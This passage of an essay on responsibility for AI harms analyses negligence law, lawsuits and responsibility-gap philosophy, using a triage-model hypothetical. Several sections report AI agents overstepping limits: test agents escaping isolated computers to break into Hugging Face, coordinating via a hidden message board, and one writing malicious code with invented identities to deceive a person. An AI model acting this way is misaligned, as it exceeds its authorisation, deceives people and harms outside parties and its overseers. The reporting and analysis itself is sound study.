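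Developers can also have a reason not to look for shortcuts, because once they find one they have to fix it or risk a negligence claim. The objective standard removes part of this incentive, because a developer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about a shortcut if a reasonable developer would have run the check. But where the formula does not require a check, a developer may still be legally safer not running it.

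New findings about AI agents are coming out quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a fictional cybersecurity task 122 times and counted 19 unauthorised actions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into approving it. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, and no real harm followed.

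One run can contain several unauthorised actions, so the share of runs that went wrong may be lower than the total suggests. Even so, a developer that now gives such agents internet access without close supervision can hardly claim to be surprised if they misuse it. The finding became public in August, after the Hugging Face incident in July, so it cannot be held against OpenAI in that case. Whether OpenAI was careless in July depends on what it knew at the time.

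### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the incident

OpenAI had received several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The table combines OpenAI's account with details of its technical report taken from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
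| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage of an internal software service | The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity, after the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigated |

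OpenAI says the leaders who responded to the outage in early July did not know about the message board. But the on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to it about a week earlier. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so poor communication between teams would be a weak defence. Poor communication matters more when judging individuals, because perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew all the facts.

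OpenAI has described its own failings in two slightly different ways. Its blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report as saying they "could have". Only "should" comes close to admitting a breach of duty, and OpenAI says in both versions that it is speaking with hindsight.

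The kind of harm was foreseeable by the end of June. OpenAI staff had already seen agents get onto the internet against the rules, and the agents were taking a test of how well they could break into software. Staff didn't have to predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face, or how, just as nobody in Edinburgh had to predict the explosion.

Some of the missing precautions also seem easy to have taken. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. It also left out ChatGPT's standing instructions and set-up in order to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later found that including these could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. Monitoring, however, would not have affected the measurement, because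 it lets staff watch the agents without restricting them.

A coalition of state attorneys general has asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it can show that such tests are safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But OpenAI uses the tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so ending them could create risks elsewhere. Pausing them for a few days in June, while staff found out what the agents were doing, would have been a much smaller burden than stopping them altogether.

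Causation is harder to establish. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and when staff received one on 27 June, they let the test continue. The repairs in early July did not stop the agents either, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

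After the warnings in May and June, OpenAI's decision to carry on without closer monitoring looks careless, even on its own account of the facts. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the isolated computers, and that the agents escaped by combining flaws unknown at the time. That would be a good answer if the July escape had been the first. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This suggests that pausing was feasible all along, though American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

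### The lawsuits

The main lawsuits over the incident do not rely on negligence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. It argued that OpenAI had broken the state's anti-hacking law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

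LASST accuses OpenAI of more than carelessness, alleging that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding finding out whether it is true. The public evidence fits negligence better. Staff saw signs of trouble and misjudged them, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they expected an attack on another company or chose not to find out about one.

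California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, also under the Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the whole public shares. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. "Ignored" suggests recklessness, while "missed" suggests negligence at most.

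The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But only the cases OpenAI knew about before July can show that it should have expected the attack on Hugging Face. Some incidents came to light only later. Constantin mentions a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, which became public after July.

The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. If OpenAI's version is right, its monitoring worked, but about a week too late.

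*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

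Some evidence supports the claim that other companies work in similar ways. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, one of the two groups that reviewed the agents' transcripts, has told Congress that many leading developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a company that defends itself this way is making the tug owner's argument from 1932, and following common practice is no excuse if the whole industry takes too little care.

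On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites several incidents in which agents acted without human direction, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

A court may rule on negligence in a different case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. Two of its ten claims are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Two more treat ChatGPT as a defective product.

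### The defence that California has ruled out

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not use that defense in California for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though no employee told them to attack. In the triage case, the rule would apply to the hospitals as well as the developer.

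The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but Air Canada had made a similar argument. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

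Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the new rule would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The state Senate then amended the bill to clarify what defendants could still argue. The final text allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, as well as evidence that someone else was at fault.

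The triage developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the shortcut, that the missing checks would not have found it, or that the hospitals should have noticed the pattern. But it cannot deny that the deaths were its doing just because the model picked up the shortcut by itself.

If training produced a pattern nobody had chosen, a developer may use that fact to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, but not to argue that the model caused the harm instead of the developer. These arguments can be hard to separate, and judges will have to decide which one a defendant is really making.

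The section also does not make anyone liable without fault. Families who sue for negligence still have to prove a breach, and given the figures above, the families in the triage case probably could not.

### The European Commission's inquiries

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most advanced models must look for the dangers those models create and limit them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. In October it formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

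Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies may have a defence under the AI Act regardless of how careful they were, because the Act exempts research and both companies' agents broke into outside systems during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. If they are right, a developer could be negligent under California law for how it ran a test without violating the AI Act.

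## The argument that nobody can be blamed

Suppose the hospitals in the triage case watched their results as closely as anyone could expect. Then six patients died even though nobody was careless. Some philosophers conclude that nobody deserves blame for deaths like these, and that this is a serious problem. Others reply either that such deaths are ordinary accidents or that somebody does deserve blame.

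### Machines that learn

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause a growing number of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose a different course.
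2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described takes over control and responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
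4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.
5. People will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. The gap will therefore remain until morality and the law find a way to deal with it.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

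Several examples illustrate the third step. A vehicle on Mars films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the program was sound and that the vehicle learned the behavior that led to the accident on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a costly meeting. In a third, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

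Matthias also describes a Mars vehicle that does not learn. A technician on Earth steers it by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for this loss either, and that society bears the cost. It is not obvious why losing the learning vehicle should be more troubling. Matthias answers partly that such cases are becoming more common, and partly that the machine's own behaviour caused the loss, rather than the weather. But becoming more common does not make these cases a different kind of accident, and the second point matters only if a machine's behaviour warrants blame in a way that a sandstorm does not.

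The third step fits the triage model fairly well, even if the model stopped learning before the hospitals began to use it. Matthias points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. People can test it with examples, but they can't look up what it has or hasn't learned. Tools such as sparse autoencoders now let researchers read some of what goes on inside a model, so the point is weaker than it was in 2004. It still holds for a pattern that nobody has thought to look for.

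The first step is easier to attack, because it depends on how much a person must be able to predict. Suppose an elevator company knows that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias does not think this is enough to make the company responsible, since it does not rule out a particular error. That is a strict version of the narrow view of foreseeability. On the broad view, a company that knows some passengers will be stranded may know enough to be responsible. Matthias also admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", though many critics consider it the main one.

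### Weapons that choose their targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers a machine that kills deliberately, whereas the robot dog hurts the child by accident. An aircraft controlled by an AI system bombs a column of soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the system's orders were clear. It had reasons for the bombing, for instance that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime.

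Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible and rejects each candidate. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. More importantly, the programmers designed it to learn and make its own choices. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

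Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.

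Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the death happened. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents with nobody to blame, but objects to a weapon that typically makes blame impossible.

This problem already arises without machines when children are used as soldiers. A child can make decisions that the commander does not control, yet may not understand enough to deserve blame for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in the same position for the foreseeable future, because they will be too independent for their commanders to be responsible and not developed enough to be responsible themselves.

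Requiring a person to approve every attack would help at first, but Sparrow expects the speed of combat to make this impractical. Approval may also be a weak check if the person depends on the machine for information. A pilot who fires because a computer has identified an aircraft as hostile relies on the machine much as a nurse does when seeing patients in the order the triage model suggests.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that really make their own choices. In his view, the weapons that existed in 2007 were still like artillery. So is the triage model, which sorts notes by a learned pattern and has no aim of its own that could compete with the hospitals'. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the argument better, because they found a target that nobody had given them, and some went ahead while others refused.

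### The wish to punish someone

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), starts from what people want after someone has been harmed. Compensation is easier to provide, since the law could make companies pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund could pay the victims. But people also want to punish someone who deserves it, and compensation can't give them such a person.

Danaher argues that people who are harmed look for a culprit to punish, and that robots will cause more harm as they take on more work. The robots will not be fit targets for punishment, and their makers often won't be either, because they neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. People will therefore often find nobody to punish, which Danaher calls a *retribution gap*.

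Some evidence supports the first claim. All known societies punish wrongdoers, and people in experiments will punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match the punishment to what the offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterring others.

Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only for gross negligence or worse, not for ordinary negligence. This makes the retribution gap much wider than a gap in compensation. A developer that unreasonably skipped a $100,000 check might have to compensate the families even though nobody there deserves punishment. When hundreds of people have worked on a product, each may deserve so little blame that the total seems too small for the harm.

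A strict believer in retribution would say there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher concedes this. The retribution gap is a mismatch between the punishment people want and what would be fair, and it matters because people may find a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone. It could also give reformers a chance to argue for a justice system less focused on retribution.

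People might blame the machine itself, as participants did in Carro and Lagnado's experiment. Danaher compares this to a scene in the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, in which a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Blaming the machine may be satisfying, but a company could exploit it. Some studies have found that people blame robots more if they look human, so a company could deflect blame it deserved by giving its robots faces.

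Another option is to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders do for their troops. If the rule is known in advance, this is fairer than picking someone afterwards. But if a manager must always answer for the harm, that manager will sometimes be innocent. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for crimes by troops with whom he had reportedly lost contact.

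### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems that people tend to discuss under one name. The absence of anyone to blame is only one of these. The last column applies each problem to the triage case.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | How it could arise in the triage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car with an automated driving system crashes in a way that nobody could have predicted or prevented | Everyone took reasonable care and six patients died |
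| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system | A nurse cannot say why a patient had to wait |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A government relies on software whose details a private company keeps secret | A public hospital cannot find out how the developer's model ranks people |
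| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Managers look only at a product's technical benefits | The developer and the hospitals each expect the other to check for unequal error rates |

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this gap is older than AI, because large companies and bureaucracies can also do harm without any one person deserving blame. They think AI makes the problem worse by adding opaque software and involving more people. With a car, these can include the driver, the manufacturer, the software suppliers, the other drivers whose data the car learned from and the agency that sets the standards.

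The gaps can also occur separately. Air Canada's chatbot, rather than an employee, gave a passenger false information about a discount. The passenger could have asked an employee how they knew, and the employee could have checked the information or taken it back. A chatbot can produce the words of a retraction, but it is doubtful that it can vouch for a statement as a person does. The tribunal could still make the airline pay without finding an employee who deserved blame.

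### Calling it an accident

A culpability gap is a mismatch between the blame a harm warrants and the blame anyone deserves. When lightning kills a hiker, nobody deserves blame, but there is no gap because the death does not warrant any. Critics can therefore deny that there is a gap by arguing either that the harm warrants no blame or that someone deserves the blame.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller take the first approach. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of AI systems if their makers reduce the total risk as far as technically feasible and minimise the risk to each person.

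The triage model lowers the number of missed emergencies from 500 a year to 300, but it may still fail the condition about each person. Suppose that 100,000 of the 2 million patients speak little of the local language, that all 40 emergencies missed because of the shortcut were among them, and that the other 260 were spread evenly over all patients. The model then misses an emergency in about 1 in 1,900 of these patients and 1 in 7,700 of everyone else. The old method missed one in 4,000 overall. If that rate was the same for both groups, the new model roughly halved the risk for most people and doubled it for a minority.

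That is unfair to the minority, but it does not mean anyone is to blame. Nobody knew about the difference, and by assumption nobody should have known. Simpson and Müller ask for the lowest risk that is technically feasible, and it is debatable whether a fix was feasible before anyone had thought of the problem.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have long experience with bridges and can say which precautions are normal, but they have much less experience with triage models. This is a good objection to calling every AI failure an accident, but it does not show that none of them are. In the triage case, the comparison of costs and risks gives at least a rough idea of what care is reasonable.

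*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the gap for a different reason. It treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Besides blaming and punishing, people respond to harm by asking for explanations, correcting what went wrong and changing what they expect of one another. A defender of the gap can accept all this and still say that something is missing if none of these responses amounts to blaming someone who deserves it.

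How much it matters that nobody can be blamed depends on what one thinks blame is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about *reactive attitudes*, feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to how others treat them. If these feelings are central to responsibility, it is a real problem that the families have nobody to direct their anger at. Correcting the model may be enough if responsibility is mainly about preventing harm.

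### Choosing to release an unpredictable model

The second approach is to find somebody who deserves blame after all. Nobody controls each ranking that the triage model produces, but the developer's decision to release it and the hospitals' decision to use it were ordinary human choices.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends this view with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but he is responsible for the injury because he chose to drive knowing that a seizure was possible. In the same way, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows or should know that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows or should know that it may hit a cyclist. The chapter also uses Sparrow's example of child soldiers but reaches the opposite conclusion,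 because most people would hold the officer who gave a child a gun responsible for what the child did with it.

Johannes Himmelreich made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2019. He argued that commanders can control whether such weapons inflict harm, even without making the decision to fire, and can be responsible because they are in command.

These arguments are a good answer to the claim that nobody had control. Matthias looks for control at the moment when the machine acts, but people are often responsible for things they started and could not stop. Sparrow replies that the officer then risks punishment for a decision the machine made. That is a reason to be careful about how much blame the officer gets, and for what, but it doesn't excuse the decision to use the weapon.

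However, control over a decision does not make the decision wrong. The driver with epilepsy deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctors had told him it was safe to drive, most people would feel sorry for both him and the cyclist. The triage developer resembles the driver in that case. After running every standard test, it released a model that was expected to miss fewer emergencies than the old method. The developer is therefore to blame for releasing the model only if doing so was careless, and the facts suggest it was not.

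The chapter allows for this, since it claims only that a lack of control does not necessarily create a gap and accepts that there may be one if the consequences are unforeseeable. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. That may be true if responsibility includes more than blame, but in the triage case it is hard to name even one person who deserves blame.

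Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) combine both approaches in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that every harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, so there is never a responsibility gap. They say people should build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk, and they call the lack of control over a machine that falls short of this a *control gap*.

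The idea of a control gap draws attention to something people can fix. A triage model that doubles the risk for patients who speak little of the local language arguably has a control gap, whether or not anyone deserves blame. But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can rule out responsibility gaps only if a harm never calls for blame when nobody is at fault. Sparrow would say that the massacre of the surrendering soldiers calls for blame even if nobody is at fault. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) describes the concept of a responsibility gap as defective and suggests replacing it with two, one for gaps that concern knowledge and one for cases where control is in the wrong place.

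### Too many hands

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge and nearly 200 people died. A crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the captain had no light to show that they were open. The ship was also unstable. This is an example of the *problem of many hands*, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to say how responsible each of them is.

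Joan Llorca Albareda argued in 2025 that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to this problem and to older questions about whether groups can be responsible. If so, AI does not raise a new problem, and there may be no gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says that several people were responsible for the ferry disaster, and that the difficulty is finding out how much each contributed.

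But a group can also do something harmful without any member being at fault. Suppose a hospital committee of three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, has to decide whether to use a new model. Under their rules, the hospital will use it if a majority finds it accurate, a majority finds it secure and a majority finds it fair. Each member has one doubt.

| | Accurate? | Secure? | Fair? | Would this person use the model? |
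|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The model passes each vote by two to one, so the hospital uses it, although all three members oppose using it. If the model then harms a patient, Ana and the others can each say that they voted honestly and opposed using it. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2011) use the term *responsibility void* for situations in which no member of a committee is responsible for its decision.

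Voids like this are usually avoidable. The committee could add a final vote on whether to use the model, and all three would then vote no. If they notice the contradictory result and say nothing, they share the blame for what follows. The void is real only if none of them knows what the others think and none could reasonably have seen the flaw in the rules. Whoever wrote the rules may also deserve some blame.

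Llorca Albareda's argument explains a good deal about large AI projects, but it does not fully explain the triage case. If one person had collected the data, trained the model, tested it and run the hospitals, the model would still have learned the shortcut, and that person would have been just as unaware of it. Having many people involved makes it harder to find a culprit, but the more basic difficulty in the triage case is that nobody knew what the model had learned.

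### A proof that responsibility cannot always be divided

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give a mathematical version of the gap. They treat responsibility for an outcome as something to be divided into shares among people and AI agents, and they set four conditions:

- Only those who made a difference to the outcome get a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
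- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 1.

They prove that no division can meet all four if people and highly autonomous AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when a model advises a doctor and then adapts to the doctor's response. Each AI agent in the loop has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the agent acts outside what people would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of people's beliefs. The lowest score in the loop is *a*.

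Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so nobody else can have a share. Because the AI agents are hard to predict, no participant can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the loop has *n* participants, their shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This is less than 1 whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

With three participants, the threshold is about 0.667. If *a* is 0.7, each participant can have a share of at most 0.3. The shares then add up to no more than 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits or oversight boards would not help unless they made the agents less autonomous.

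The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is, at least approximately, a mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent does on its own. It further assumes that the influences around the loop settle down over time, and that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it.

The theorem may apply to few systems so far. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through an invented clinical system with a score of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667. A group of trading agents comes close at 0.621 but crosses the threshold only when given more autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 systems. The simulations confirmed that the formulas behave as the proof predicts but used no data from real systems. The theorem does not apply if influence runs in only one direction. In the triage case, the model ranks the patients and the staff act on the ranking,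 so there is no loop unless the staff's decisions feed back into the model.

The second condition is also hard to accept. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver with six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He foresees a one in six chance that the stranger will die. If the stranger dies, the condition limits the man's share of responsibility to one sixth, even though he alone is to blame. The other five sixths would belong to nobody. The four conditions therefore conflict even in a case with one person and no AI, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the conditions themselves.

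Anyone who believes in blameless accidents will reject the requirement that the shares of responsibility always add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that relaxing this requirement raises the threshold but does not remove it, as long as some fixed amount of responsibility must be assigned for every outcome. For a blameless accident, that amount would be zero. They note that the problem disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole, without dividing its responsibility among its members.

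### Whether a gap would be a bad thing

Even if responsibility gaps exist, they may not matter much. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about them to say more clearly when they occur and why they matter. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility is missing and be indifferent to it, just as a calamity that bothers nobody makes no sense. But this is mostly a point about words. If a "gap" has to be a problem by definition, Königs can describe the same situation without using the word.

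Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who expect to avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims may be less likely to receive compensation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* answers that preventing harm does not always require blame. If a recruitment algorithm ignores applications from women, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. Blame can also express respect for a victim, but so can other things, such as a funeral.

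A repair fixes a fault after it has done harm, while the prospect of blame can make people look for faults beforehand. The incentive argument is therefore strong when the people who escape blame could have done better. It is much weaker when nobody could reasonably have done better, because developers who were blamed anyway would mostly learn that being careful doesn't protect them from blame.

Some philosophers go further and welcome certain gaps. Danaher returned to the subject in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), which considers decisions that are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone. A nurse with one free bed and two patients who need it has to turn one away, and may be troubled by it for years. The nurse could pass the decision to someone else, but that person would then bear the burden. Danaher suggests that a machine could make the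 choice with less of a burden on people, provided that we accept the resulting gap in responsibility.

In 2023, Lauritz Munch, Jens Christian Bjerring and Jakob Mainz argued more broadly that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, even if the person feels no distress about it and the choice was not tragic. If so, there is some reason to let a machine make decisions that carry a high risk of wrongdoing. They present this as one reason among others, not as a general case for automation.

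Both arguments are based on a benefit to the people who would otherwise decide, but patients are worse off if the decisions get worse or if nobody can explain them. A gap of this kind seems worth having only if the machine decides at least as well as a person would and somebody still watches the results. The triage model meets the first condition overall, but perhaps not for patients who speak little of the local language. Its errors were misjudgments of how ill those patients were, not tragic choices, since nobody had to choose between them and other patients.

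### When a real gap remains

The critics are right about many supposed gaps, but not necessarily all of them. A real culpability gap remains if a case meets all of these conditions:

1. The harm calls for blame and is not just a misfortune.
2. Nobody was at fault in building the model, releasing it or watching over it.
3. Nobody was to blame for not knowing about the danger.
4. The fault is not just hidden, or spread over so many people that it is hard to see.
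5. The model itself does not deserve blame.

The attack on Hugging Face fails the second condition because OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble and let the tests continue. If it had come without warning, it would be a strong candidate, since breaking into another company's systems is the kind of thing people deserve blame for, and nobody told the agents to do it.

The triage case is almost the reverse. It meets the second and third conditions if the hospitals were paying attention and nobody had a specific reason to suspect note length. It also meets the fourth, since investigating further would not find a culprit. It very likely meets the fifth too, if Sparrow is right that blaming something that cannot suffer makes no sense.

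The first condition is the doubtful one. The six deaths were probably a blameless accident, though blame seems fitting because the model gave less attention to people like those who died. A nurse who knowingly pushed patients down the list because their notes were short would deserve blame. But the model did not know that short notes could mean a language barrier, and it did not disregard anyone's life as Sparrow's aircraft did. Its mistake is more like a hidden crack in a bridge. The families may well still experience the deaths as a retribution gap.

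This verdict holds only until someone discovers the shortcut. If the hospitals keep using the model unchanged after that and a seventh patient dies because of it, some people will deserve blame for that death.

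## Whether the model itself can be blamed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories of moral responsibility usually describe human beings whose actions have clear and direct effects. To decide whether an AI model could deserve blame, philosophers have to ask which human abilities matter and whether a model has them. The abilities usually proposed are acting on one's own aims, responding to reasons, knowing what one is doing, and being able to take responsibility for an act and explain it. Many philosophers add that whoever did it must be able to respond to blame or punishment.

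The triage model fails almost all of these tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are much harder to judge, because they wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some wrote that the break-in was wrong.

Everyday language makes it easy to blame a model without checking whether it meets the tests for responsibility. Researchers routinely write that a model "knows" it is being evaluated or "wants" to pass. A forum post, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, accepts that such words predict what a model will do, but objects that they also suggest there is somebody who could answer for it. Before language models, anything that could give reasons could also answer for its actions, so nobody had to ask whether something could do the first without the second.

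### Aims of its own

The triage model turns notes into a ranking. The hospitals chose that goal, and the model does nothing when no notes come in.

The Hugging Face agents also started with a goal that people gave them, which was to break into a test program using one particular weakness. OpenAI calls their actions unintended and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. Much of the evidence fits this. Greenblatt reports an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were looking for information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. (An AI model did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.)

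But the same analysis found that 21 agents joined partly to help other agents, and some gave up their own chances of success to do so. One group project needed volunteers to take down their own target program to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. An agent considering such an experiment wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

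Nobody had told the agents to help the group, and doing so sometimes interfered with their assigned goal, so "byproduct" is not quite the right word. Some of these agents had aims of their own, if that means pursuing goals nobody assigned, even when this interferes with the assigned one.

### Responding to reasons

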